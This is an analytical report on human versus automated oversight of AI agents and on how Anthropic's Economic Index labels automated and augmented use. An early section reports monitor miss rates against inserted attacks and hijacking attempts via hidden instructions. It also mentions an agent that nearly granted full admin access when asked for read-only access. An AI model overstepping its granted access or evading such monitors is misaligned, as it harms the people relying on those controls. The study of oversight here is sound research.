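People added so little mainly because they missed most of what they saw, rather than because their misses overlapped with the check's. Together, people and the check caught 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. If their misses had been unrelated, the total would have been 90.5%, which is still a small gain. People would first have to catch far more to be a useful second line of defence here.

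The study shows that routine approval added almost nothing to this check when commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic built the check to block destructive commands. People have more to offer when a command looks harmless but is dangerous for a reason only they know, such as whose job an agent is about to cancel. The study did not test such cases. It also doesn't report how many safe commands people or the check wrongly refused, so it can't show which was better overall at telling safe commands from dangerous ones.

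A company could use another AI model as the second checker instead, but the two models may share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, while independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, although defining the right answer as the majority view of 100 people may favor the human panels.

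Voting among models can even be less accurate than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to be wrong together and outvoted it. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could have helped on those problems. That share was more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models would predict, though the finding rests on only 17 problems.

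Choosing a checker from a different developer is a common precaution, but it has limited benefit. Gorbett and colleagues found that it reduced the correlation between two models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' internal activity, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family, much as the testers' low detection rate mattered more than their overlap with the automated check.

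Some checks fail for different reasons than language models do. Dasu and colleagues recommend looking up package names in the official registry. This would expose a nonexistent package however convincingly a model described it, but it would fail if an attacker had already registered the name. Gorbett and colleagues propose a logical test that also needs no human judgement. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they share an error, whichever statement is true. However, a model that consistently gives the wrong answer would pass this test.

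### What people add to an AI's accuracy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) breaks this down into a gain of 0.46 where people were better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better.

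Those results are mostly out of date, because the experiments dated from 2020 to 2023 and largely used simpler systems. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the overall loss did not appear in the 2022–23 studies alone. But newer research still shows a loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents collect and analyse 420 newer papers on generative AI. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, combinations trailed whichever of the person or the AI did better alone by 0.35 standard deviations. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although other differences between the experiments could explain this.

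An overseer who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful, as long as they are right in some cases where the AI is wrong and someone knows when to listen to them. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured both conditions with 416 people and 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is being deceptive. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI was right 65.3% of the time.

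People were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of the questions. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have been about 22%, so people and AI fail together to some extent. Their errors were still less correlated than those of two AI models (0.41 compared with 0.60). Someone who always knew which answer to trust would have been right 78% of the time. In practice, even the best method tested in each setting did slightly worse on average than always using the better source. Because Shi and colleagues chose questions that models find hard, people would have less to correct in work that the AI does well.

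Showing people an AI's answers made them worse at catching its mistakes. When Shi's team gave people three candidate answers from an AI, the people were right on 20.6% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help. Their overall accuracy barely changed, because they also agreed with the AI more often when it was right. A company that measured only overall accuracy would not notice that its reviewers were correcting the AI less often.

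The way people get help seems to matter. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers sent only the AI's low-confidence answers to people and kept the rest. This was more accurate than using the AI alone. Accuracy was 89.3% when people worked unaided and 91.3% when they could see the search results and evidence the AI had found. People clearly added to the AI's accuracy here, but this depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. Confident errors never reach a person, and most of the false answers Dasu and colleagues collected carried no warning.

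People can review well when reviewing is their only job. Without AI help, Shi's committees recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in the middle of other work. The two tasks differ a good deal, since Shi's raters knew what they were looking for and unsafe plans were presumably much more common than dangerous commands. The raters may also have been quick to call plans unsafe, since their accuracy on safe plans improved with AI help. The contrast still fits Parasuraman's finding that people detected failures efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task.

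### Replacing human review

The case for replacing human review with automated checks is strongest for routine approval of individual actions. Anthropic's check caught over six times as many dangerous commands as people did, and its detection rate did not fall in long sessions. If people approve nearly everything anyway, approval prompts take up attention they could give to decisions they do consider.

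The check misses some attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the stronger version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Other tests, which Anthropic commissioned, are weak evidence that the check prevents hijacking, because the models resisted nearly all attempts even with safeguards off. None of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's agents with hidden instructions succeeded while the check was on, compared with 0.09% with safeguards off.

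Those who want to keep people involved argue that someone has to judge whether the goal is right. An automated check can compare an action with a request. At Anthropic, one such check stopped an agent that was about to grant full administrative control after being asked to grant read-only access to billing data.

However, if the request itself is a mistake, an action can match it perfectly and still do harm. Margondai and colleagues therefore want people to focus on specifying the work and verifying the results, though they find little sign of this shift in labour-market data so far.

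People may also be needed for failures that nobody anticipated. Bainbridge argued that written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so plants rely on operators to fill the gaps. There is little evidence that people do this well alongside AI. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 study in which people and an AI together did no better than the AI alone on cases unlike those it was trained on. However, Shi and colleagues found that people corrected the AI relatively often on questions about deceptive models, and deception might be the kind of failure an AI checker is least likely to report.

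The accountability argument for human oversight does not depend on how accurately people review. Bainbridge expected people to remain in high-risk systems partly because the public would not accept such systems without them. But a person who catches one dangerous command in seven cannot vouch for an agent's work, even if they sign off on it. It makes more sense to hold someone responsible for deciding what the agent may access and how the company tests its checks, since a person can do both jobs properly.

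Much of the disagreement is about whether an automated check will miss the same things as the agent it supervises. Anthropic makes both its agent and its check, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), for the UK AI Security Institute, that the most capable models are becoming harder to oversee. Both points are reasons to keep some human review that does not start from an AI's verdict, particularly for plans and irreversible actions.

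Bainbridge foresaw a problem with that division of labour. She wrote that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. Reviewers who see only the cases that an automated check cannot settle will get the hardest decisions and little of the everyday practice that would help them decide well.

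## How usage logs classify automated and augmented use

Anyone who wants to treat delegation as a warning sign needs a way to count it. The percentages in Anthropic's Economic Index depend on how people behave, which conversations Anthropic samples, and how an AI model sorts them.

### From conversations to percentages

In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) analyzed one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, excluding business customers. Claude first judged whether each conversation might involve a task that someone does for a living. It then matched the conversation to one of nearly 20,000 task descriptions in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. In response to a separate prompt, Claude chose which of five patterns best described how the user was working with it.

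Anthropic's staff analyze the conversations without reading them, using the system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe in *Clio* (2024). A model extracts facts about each conversation, such as its topic or language, and analysts see only totals and summaries of groups. The Index includes a task only if it appears in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so Anthropic can afford to repeat the analysis every few months. Outside researchers can download the counts, but because the conversations are private, they can't reread one to check its label.

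The Index counts conversations, so someone who starts fifty in a week counts fifty times as much as someone who starts one. Handa and colleagues found that counting accounts instead made little difference to the mix of occupations. They did not make that comparison for the split between automated and augmented use, where a few people who delegate heavily could have a larger effect.

### The five categories

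Two of the five patterns count as automated use and three as augmented use. The examples come from Handa and colleagues.

| Pattern | Counts as | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automated | Hands over a whole task with minimal interaction | "Format this technical documentation in Markdown" |
| Feedback loop | Automated | Mainly reports what happened when they tried Claude's work | Pasting in one error message after another from a Python script |
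| Task iteration | Augmented | Refines Claude's output over several exchanges | Asking for a marketing strategy, then for concrete metrics in it |
| Learning | Augmented | Asks for an explanation | "Can you explain how neural networks work?" |
| Validation | Augmented | Has their own work checked | Asking whether a database query is correct |

Most directive conversations involved writing or generating other content, and nearly all feedback loops were about code. Validation was the smallest category and consisted almost entirely of people checking translations.

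Each conversation gets one label. Claude is instructed to pick the most frequent pattern if there are several, and to answer "None" if unsure. A conversation in which someone asks six questions about a tax rule and then has Claude write the whole client letter would probably be labeled as learning, although the letter is the part the client will rely on.

The hardest line to draw is between feedback loops, which count as automated use, and task iteration, which counts as augmented use. Both involve plenty of back-and-forth. In the original prompt, the difference is whether the user passes on facts from outside, such as an error message, or applies their own judgement to what Claude has written. In June 2026, however, Anthropic illustrated a feedback loop with a user who has an email edited and then asks for it to be more casual, which is task iteration under the 2025 definition. One loose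 example doesn't prove that Anthropic changed its instructions to the model, but if the instructions did change, some conversations would have moved from augmented to automated use without anyone behaving differently.

In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who repeatedly had the assistant debug or check their code scored lowest on the quiz, which is some support for treating feedback loops as delegation.

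### The Claude.ai series

| Conversations from | Automated use | Augmented use | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 41% | 56% | 3% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| February 2026 | 44% | 53% | 3% |

Anthropic's charts date the first row January 2025, but the conversations come from 16 to 23 December 2024. Augmented use was also more common than automated use in another sample, from February and March 2025. The February 2026 figures come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a set of notes on the March 2026 report. In the March report, Anthropic (2026) described the rise in augmented use as slight and attributed it to small increases in validation and learning.

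Most of the change came from directive conversations, which rose from 27% of the total in the first sample to 39% in August 2025, then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic (2026) concluded in January that the underlying trend was still towards automation, but slower than the August figure had suggested. February's figures do not continue that trend, but a change of one percentage point is too small to be evidence against it.

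The first report gave different figures for the same period, 57% augmented and 43% automated. Those add up to 100%, while Anthropic's current figures add up to 97%. The first report almost certainly left out the conversations that Claude had labelled "None". The dataset's documentation, a copy of which Baselight hosts, also defines the automated percentage as a share of "classifiable" conversations. Leaving out the other 3% could also account for the difference arithmetically. If the unrounded current figures were 55.6% and 41.4%, for instance, they would become 57.3% and 42.7%.

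The difference is small, but the changes people want to detect are small too. Automated use grew by four points in eleven months when measured the same way at both dates, but comparing the first report's 43% with November's 45% suggests that it grew by only two points.

A more serious problem with the August peak is that its size depended on which model labelled the conversations. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) announced that automated use had overtaken augmented use for the first time. Appel, McCrory and colleagues had labelled the conversations with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. When they relabelled the same conversations with the previous model, Sonnet 3.7, automated use came to 45% instead of 49%. With automated use at 45%, augmented use would still have been ahead unless more than a tenth of the conversations were unclassified. So the reported crossover probably depended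 on the choice of model.

The evidence for a rise in directive conversations is stronger. Appel and colleagues still found a significant increase with the older model, and the increase appeared across a wide range of occupations, so a change in the kinds of task people brought to Claude does not explain it.

For November, Anthropic again changed the model it used to label conversations, this time to Sonnet 4.5. Automated use then fell by four points, the same as the gap between the two earlier models when they labelled identical conversations. Anthropic says that such effects tend to be modest, and the fall in directive conversations was larger, at seven points, and broad-based, so the new model probably doesn't explain all of it. Relabelling the November conversations with Sonnet 4 would be an easy way to find out how much it does explain.

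### How accurate the labels are

In the main test of the five labels, Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand and judged that Claude had chosen the best label for 90.7% of them. With a sample this small, chance alone could move that figure by about five percentage points either way.

The test may also have slightly overstated the accuracy of Claude's labels. The reviewers judged labels that Claude had already assigned, and agreeing with a label is easier than choosing the same one independently. They could also read only conversations on which users had submitted feedback, and Handa and colleagues acknowledge that these probably differ from ordinary ones.

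An error rate of around 9% need not ruin the series. Confusing learning with validation changes nothing, because both count as augmented use. Suppose, though, that every error crosses the line, and that a fraction e of conversations on each side ends up on the other. If the true automated share is t, then:

measured share = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e

With e at 10%, a true share of 40% is measured as 42%, and a true share of 50% as 50%. The Index would then show a rise of eight percentage points when the real rise was ten. Errors that are constant over time and equally likely in both directions make real changes look smaller, but they don't produce false ones.

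The measured share of automated conversations can change between reports even when the true share doesn't, because different models can make different classification errors. Suppose the true share stays at 45%. If one model mislabels 10% of augmented conversations and 2% of automated ones, the measured share is 49.6%. If its successor mislabels 2% of augmented conversations and 10% of automated ones, the measured share falls eight points to 41.6%, even though both models classify more than 90% of conversations correctly. Readers can therefore learn little from a single accuracy figure about whether two reports are comparable. To judge that, they would need Anthropic to publish the error rates in each direction for every model it uses.

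Anthropic's other accuracy tests cover topic and task labels rather than automation and augmentation. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Recognising that a conversation is about tax is much easier than judging how much of the work the user has handed over. In the first Index report, reviewers accepted 95% of the broadest task labels but only 86% of the most detailed ones.

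Even a correct label describes only what happens in the chat. Handa and colleagues point out that users may edit Claude's answer elsewhere, so some conversations that look like complete delegation are the first stage of joint work.

### Traffic from the developer interface

Companies can also build Claude into their own software through a developer interface, or API. Anthropic reports on this traffic separately, and its automated share is much higher. In August 2025, 77% was automated and 12% augmented. In November, about three-quarters was still automated, and 64% of all records were directive, twice the proportion on Claude.ai.

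These figures do not measure delegation in the same way. Each API record is a single request and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, because nothing links the requests when they arrive. The sender is often a program. If a billing system sends Claude 5,000 emails to sort one by one, the logs may show 5,000 directive records, although a person decided to delegate the job only once.

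In its March 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that automated use of the API had "decreased sharply" by February. PPC Land, a trade publication, attributes the fall to a change in how API workflows are classified, and other details in Anthropic's report support that reading. If that is right, the fall does not show that businesses had begun to work with Claude instead of handing tasks over.

By then, Claude Code accounted for a large share of API traffic. Anthropic explains that this programming agent splits a piece of work into many smaller requests, each labeled separately. An engineer might type one instruction to fix a bug, and the agent might then make thirty requests as it opens files and runs tests. On its own, a request to open one of those files doesn't look much like a person delegating a task or collaborating on one.

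Anthropic also says that augmented use of the API rose only slightly. If automated use fell sharply, then most of the difference must have gone to records that fit none of the five patterns. We would expect this if agents were breaking their work into fragments that are hard to label, but not if people were taking work back. Anthropic describes coding as moving from joint work on Claude.ai to more automated work through the API. Two other API uses, sales outreach and automated trading, at least doubled their share of traffic in three months.

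In the part of the logs where agents do most of their work, the automated share fell while delegation probably increased. To anyone using that share as a warning sign, the danger would have appeared to decrease.

### Rating how much Claude decides

In January 2026, Anthropic added a rating of autonomy, meaning how far the user leaves decisions to Claude, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The older labels did not capture this. For example, a request to translate a paragraph into French counts as automated use because the user hands over the whole task, but Claude has little to decide because the original text determines most of the answer.

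A higher share of automated use can accompany lower average autonomy. In November 2025, API traffic was far more automated than Claude.ai traffic, but Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average. Between November and February, the automated share of Claude.ai use fell by a percentage point while average autonomy rose.

Autonomy is arguably the better measure for Bainbridge's purposes. Onnasch and colleagues found that automation was most likely to weaken people's performance after a failure once the machine began choosing what to do. Users who delegate a website's design may not know which choices Claude made, whereas those who delegate a translation know what the result should say, even if they can't read it.

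Anthropic's June 2026 report compared Claude's autonomy across more than 30 kinds of output. Calculations, translations and short factual answers had the lowest ratings, and apps, games and presentations were among the highest. In 26 of the 31 kinds of output shown, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for more general work. The average difference was 0.37 points, and for scripts and snippets of code it was 0.53.

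The contrast was clearest for blog posts and articles. People asked for similar things in Claude Code as in chat or Cowork, but the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

About two-thirds of the overall difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kinds of task, and the rest from Claude Code users making different things. Claude Code sessions also used Anthropic's most capable models much more often, which could have made people more willing to delegate. But among conversations using Sonnet, a mid-range model, Claude Code sessions still scored 0.26 points higher on autonomy. Using Claude Code may lead people to delegate more, or people who like to delegate may choose Claude Code. Anthropic's comparison can't separate these explanations because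 nobody assigned users to a product.

The size of these differences is hard to interpret because the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. It is therefore unclear what an average gap of 0.37 means in terms of decisions handed over. The 13 rounds and the single prompt are easier to understand because they are counts. They measure how much people steer the work while it is under way, but they don't show how carefully someone who produced a blog post with one prompt read it before publishing, or whether they read it at all.

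Anthropic tested the autonomy rating less formally than the five older labels. It compared each new classifier with a human researcher's judgements on a small set of conversations, revised or dropped those that did badly, and described those it kept as "directionally accurate". It found that autonomy ratings improved substantially when Claude reasoned in writing before answering. These tests are enough to trust that building a website scores higher than translating a letter, but they are a weak basis for drawing conclusions from a change of a tenth of a point.

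### What changed in June 2026

Earlier reports each relied on a sample from a single week, which can be unusual. In February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Since the June report, Anthropic has sampled conversations every day and published monthly totals, which should make it possible to distinguish temporary changes, such as those caused by holidays, from longer-term trends.

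An automated share calculated from the new data would also not be comparable with the Claude.ai figures up to February, because the new data combine chat with Cowork, where people give Claude longer tasks. The June report did not update the headline split, and used the automated share mainly to compare the people who had answered Anthropic's survey. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's page for the Index still showed 26 June as the date of its last update, so February 2026 is the latest point in the series.

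### How OpenAI and Microsoft sort conversations

A real shift in how people use AI should also appear in other companies' data. OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* sorted messages from its consumer service into three groups. "Asking" covers requests for information or advice, "doing" covers requests for finished output such as a draft or code, and "expressing" covers messages that seek neither. Asking made up about half of the messages and doing about 40%.

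OpenAI's "doing" category covers most of what Anthropic calls directive use, but also most task iteration, since a user who asks for a draft and then for a shorter one has asked for output twice. If people stopped revising drafts with ChatGPT and began accepting the first one, OpenAI's categories would barely show the change. The share of doing might even fall, because OpenAI counts messages and one request would replace, say, five. But the categories would clearly show a shift from asking for explanations to handing over tasks.

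In OpenAI's data, asking and doing were about equally common in mid-2024, and a year later asking was much more common. Directive use of Claude, by contrast, was growing during part of that period. Both findings can be true, because the services have different users and the categories measure different things, but OpenAI's figures don't support the idea of a general move towards delegation in chat.

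Microsoft's 2025 study of about 200,000 conversations with its Copilot chatbot gave each conversation two labels, one for the work the user wants to get done and one for the work the AI does. When someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, and the AI's work is to teach someone how to use it. In about 40% of conversations, the two labels had nothing in common.

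This distinction is useful for studying oversight because a user who gets instructions still has to do the job and so keeps some practice. If AI systems increasingly did the work that users wanted done, the two labels would match more often. But Microsoft's sample pooled conversations from the first nine months of 2024, so it provides a baseline rather than a trend. The labels also don't reflect how long the user stayed involved. A report that someone spent an hour revising with Copilot would get the same two labels as one they accepted immediately.

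## Why the automated share can move without oversight changing

Anthropic's labels describe how a user and Claude divide the work in a conversation. They leave out what the user does with the result afterwards, which is when much of the checking happens.

A conversation can count as augmented use even if the user never reviews the output. If someone asks Claude how a tax rule works, believes the answer and files a return based on it, the conversation counts as learning, which is a form of augmented use. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* overlooks this when it takes the 52% augmented share from November 2025 as a sign of close oversight, with users reviewing outputs and making the final decisions.

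### Delegating and checking

How much of a task people delegate and how carefully they check the result are separate choices, so there are four combinations:

| | User checks the output | User does not check the output |
|---|---|---|
| Automated use | A programmer gives an agent a job overnight, then reads and tests the new code in the morning | A manager has Claude write a client letter and sends it unread |
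| Augmented use | An analyst questions each assumption in a forecast and recalculates the totals | A student asks for six rewrites of an essay and never checks its facts |

Companies organise work in the first of these ways. Anthropic describes a team at Adobe whose agents build and verify web pages without asking for approval at each step, and whose engineers review the finished changes. At Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, research agents work overnight and have changes ready for review by morning. How carefully the engineers review the changes is unknown, but the review would not appear in the agent's session.

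The number of exchanges is not a reliable sign of checking either, because a user can spend a dozen turns on the tone of a blog post without questioning any of its claims. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that work conversations on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many user turns as those from the worst-paid third, and took this as a sign that people stay involved in the most valuable work. They may well stay involved, but the number of turns doesn't show whether they check the output.

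A rise in the automated share reduces checking only if people check automated work less than augmented work. Let t be the automated share, and suppose people check a fraction c₁ of automated outputs and c₂ of augmented ones. Then:

fraction checked = t × c₁ + (1 − t) × c₂

If people check 40% of automated outputs and 60% of augmented ones, a ten-point rise in the automated share lowers the overall fraction of outputs checked by only two points. If they check both kinds equally often, the rise doesn't change that fraction. But if people became careless and checked both kinds 20 points less often, the overall fraction would fall by 20 points with no change in the automated share. Conversations alone are not enough to determine either checking rate.

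### How the mix of sessions moves the share

The automated share is an average over many kinds of session, so it can change when some kinds become more common. If group i makes up a fraction wᵢ of sessions, and a fraction aᵢ of its sessions are automated, the overall share is the sum of wᵢ × aᵢ. The change between two dates splits exactly into two parts:

change in share = Σ w̄ᵢ Δaᵢ + Σ āᵢ Δwᵢ

Δ means the change between the two dates, and a bar means the average of the values at those dates. The first sum is the change within groups, which comes from people delegating more or less in the same kind of session. The second is the change in mix, which comes from groups growing or shrinking relative to each other.

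Suppose a company offers a chat service and an agent:

| | Chat | Agent | Overall automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% of sessions, 45% automated | 20% of sessions, 80% automated | 52% |
| After | 50% of sessions, 45% automated | 50% of sessions, 80% automated | 62.5% |

The share rises by 10.5 points, although nobody works differently on either product. The first sum is zero, and the second is −0.3 × 45 + 0.3 × 80 = 10.5. The 80% is invented, but it is close to the 79% of Claude Code conversations that were automated according to beSpacific's *Anthropic Economic Index*, which summarizes Anthropic's 2025 research on software development.

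The same percentages could arise in two ways. People might have moved 300 of every 1,000 sessions from chat to the agent, or they might have kept all 800 chat sessions and increased their agent sessions from 200 to 800. In the second case, augmented sessions grow from 480 to 600, so people have not given up any joint work. But automated sessions nearly double, from 520 to 1,000, so anyone with a fixed amount of time for checking has about half as much for each one.

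The split also depends on how we group the sessions. Suppose an accountant moves half of her work from chat to an agent and delegates more of it as a result. Her move is a change in mix if we group sessions by product, but a change within a group if we group them by person. She has handed over more of her work either way, so calling the change a mix effect doesn't prove that it is harmless.

Moves like the accountant's probably matter, since Anthropic attributed about two-thirds of Claude Code's 0.37-point lead in autonomy to people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest to different outputs. If average autonomy on each product stayed the same, moving a tenth of all sessions to Claude Code would raise the overall average by about 0.04 points, more than the 0.02-point rise that Business Data Solutions lists for Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026. But if the lead partly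 reflects who chooses Claude Code, the accountant's habits might change less than the gap suggests.

### Coding leaves chat

Agents can also make chat look more collaborative by taking work away from it. Suppose people have 100 chat conversations, 40 of them about coding. Of the coding conversations 60% are automated, compared with 35% of the rest. Then people move half of the coding to an agent, where 80% of sessions are automated:

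| | Coding in chat | Other chat | Automated share of chat | Automated share of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 24 of 40 automated | 21 of 60 automated | 45% | 45% |
| After | 12 of 20 automated | 21 of 60 automated | 41% | 49% |

People had delegated more, but anyone looking only at chat would conclude that they had become more collaborative. The result depends on coding being more automated than other chat use. If it were less automated, moving it out of chat would make the remaining use look more automated.

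Coding has been moving from Claude.ai to the developer interface. Anthropic reported that between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks, which are mostly coding, fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in traffic from the developer interface. These tasks made up about 37% of Claude.ai conversations in August, so their share fell by nearly seven percentage points. The figures are approximate because Anthropic switched to a different version of the occupational codes during this period.

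Over the same months, the automated share on Claude.ai fell five percentage points, from 49% to 44%. The loss of coding could explain the whole fall only if coding had been about 75 points more automated than everything else on Claude.ai, which is very unlikely. A gap of 15 points would explain one point of the fall. In November, Anthropic also found that augmented use had risen across many kinds of occupation, which a loss of coding would not cause.

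Coding's move out of chat could affect the automated share more if people moved the coding tasks they delegated most and kept the rest in chat. The remaining coding conversations would then be more collaborative on average than before, and this would appear in the formula as a change within the coding group. To detect this selective move, Anthropic would have to divide coding into narrower tasks or track the people who moved.

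In coding, too, the way people work can change without moving the automated share. Between the first sample and August 2025, directive conversations rose by 12 points but automated use rose by only eight, so feedback loops must have fallen by about four. Appel and colleagues found that over this period, requests to create new code grew from 4.1% to 8.6% of usage, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. They suggested that models had become reliable enough for users to spend less time fixing problems. A programmer who used to run Claude's code and paste back the errors, but now gets working code the first time, has moved from feedback loops to directive use. Both count as automated, so the share stays the same, but the programmer sees fewer failures and gets less practice diagnosing them.

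### Holidays, advertisements and new features

In Anthropic's spring 2026 data, personal use rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. This change in what people use Claude for could move the automated share at weekends without any change in users' ability to supervise AI.

Slower changes of this kind are harder to recognise. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations, while coursework fell by seven points. School holidays explain only part of that fall. According to Anthropic, coursework fell by 12 points in countries where most students were on a break, but also by five points where term was under way. The sampling period also overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users.

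Even a modest difference in automation between coursework and personal use could account for February's fall of about one point in the automated share. If that share were 15 points lower for personal conversations than for coursework, replacing seven points of coursework with personal use would lower the overall share by about one point. Anthropic's March report does not give the automated share for each use, so the shift could equally have raised the overall share.

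Anthropic reported more simple questions about things like sports results and the weather. A question about last night's score would probably be labelled as learning, which counts as augmented use. More of these questions would then raise the augmented share, although looking up a score has almost nothing to do with supervising an AI.

New features also change the logs. Appel and colleagues reported that tasks involving searches of electronic sources grew from 0.03% to 0.49% of usage after Anthropic introduced web search in March 2025. In January 2026, Anthropic suggested that three newer features might have encouraged the return to augmented use: file creation, memory that persists between conversations, and Skills, which let users customise Claude for particular workflows.

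File creation might have had this effect by moving work into the conversation. Someone who once copied a table from Claude into a spreadsheet and corrected it there can now ask Claude to make the corrections. The person checks as much as before, but more of the checking appears in the log. Memory could have the opposite effect, since a user who no longer has to explain their preferences can get an acceptable draft with one request. Anthropic did not test its suggestion, for instance by comparing people who used the features with people who didn't.

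### Changing the default

People see fewer permission prompts in Claude Code partly because Anthropic changed the default mode. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Enterprise customers and users of the developer interface initially had to turn it on themselves.

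Removing approval prompts need not change a session's label directly, because clicking "approve" gives Claude no new instruction. A session with one instruction and 30 approvals may look just as directive as a session with one instruction and none. But when the agent stops interrupting users, they have fewer occasions to redirect it, so their sessions may contain fewer exchanges. They may also give agents more work. Anthropic says that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers submit about 25% more code changes, although the most productive users may have been the first to adopt it. More agent work would raise the automated share by making agent sessions a larger part of the total, even if every session kept its old label.

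The new default's effect on human oversight depends on what the user did before. A developer who read every command has lost a real chance to catch errors, while the many who approved nearly everything have lost little. By June 2026, 62% of users had already bypassed the prompts at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Some of them now have more protection, because auto mode sets aside their broadest standing permissions and checks those commands automatically. All of these users could produce similar logs after the change.

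All the Index data Anthropic has published so far predate the change. The next release may therefore show a jump in automated use caused more by the new default than by any shift in users' attention.

Anthropic could find out how much the default contributed because it did not change everyone's settings at once. Users who had set their own default kept it, and Enterprise customers were due to switch later. With daily data, analysts could compare these groups before and after 14 August. People who choose their own settings probably differ from those who accept the default, so a difference in the level of automated use would be weak evidence of the default's effect. A sudden jump on that date among only the people whose default changed would be much stronger evidence, because complacency would not set in for all of them on the same day.

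### Experienced users delegate less

If people grew complacent as they got used to an AI, one might expect long-standing users to delegate the most. In February 2026, Anthropic found the opposite on Claude.ai. Business Data Solutions gives the figures:

| Type of conversation | Joined less than six months ago | Joined at least six months ago |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| Feedback loop | 11.7% | 12.1% |
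| Task iteration | 24.5% | 28.2% |
| Validation | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Learning | 21.3% | 24.7% |
| Automated share | 49.8% | 41.5% |

Anthropic had guessed a year earlier that automated use might be typical of more experienced users, but acknowledged that these results count against the idea. Longer-standing users' conversations also succeeded more often, by about five percentage points, or three when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task. Claude judged success from the text of each conversation, so the difference does not show that experienced users catch more of the errors Claude misses.

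The comparison does not follow the same people over time. People who joined early may always have preferred to work closely with Claude, and those who stopped using it are missing from the data. Suppose 100 people join. Half delegate 50% of their conversations and half delegate 30%, so the average is 40%. If 30 of the heavier delegators and 10 of the others leave, the average among those who stay falls to about 37%, although nobody has changed their habits.

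Different tasks may also explain some of the gap. Long-standing users brought more work requests and fewer personal ones, and the table does not adjust for this. Both groups gave Claude almost the same autonomy, 3.40 for the long-standing users and 3.42 for the others, so long-standing users may revise more while leaving about as many decisions to Claude.

Whatever its cause, the gap means that growth in the number of users can raise the automated share. If newcomers' share of conversations grew by ten percentage points and both groups kept their habits, the automated share would rise by about 0.8 points. An advertising campaign could cause such a rise in a week. In February, however, the automated share fell while newcomers were arriving, so other changes must have outweighed their effect.

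Other differences between users could have the same effect. Among respondents to Anthropic's survey, women's automated share was 7.3 points lower than men's after adjusting for occupation, but women made up only 12% of the sample. If more women started using Claude and behaved like those surveyed, the automated share would fall without any existing user becoming more careful.

### Lower-income countries delegate more

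Appel and colleagues found that countries with less Claude use per person had a higher automated share. They measured use by dividing a country's share of Claude.ai conversations by its share of the working-age population, so a country that scores 1 uses Claude roughly in proportion to its working-age population. Richer countries generally score higher.

Part of the difference could come from tasks. More than half of India's use was for coding, for example, compared with about a third worldwide. Appel's team therefore calculated the automated share each country would have if it brought its own tasks to Claude but delegated each at the worldwide rate:

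expected automated share = Σ (task's share of the country's use × task's worldwide automated share)
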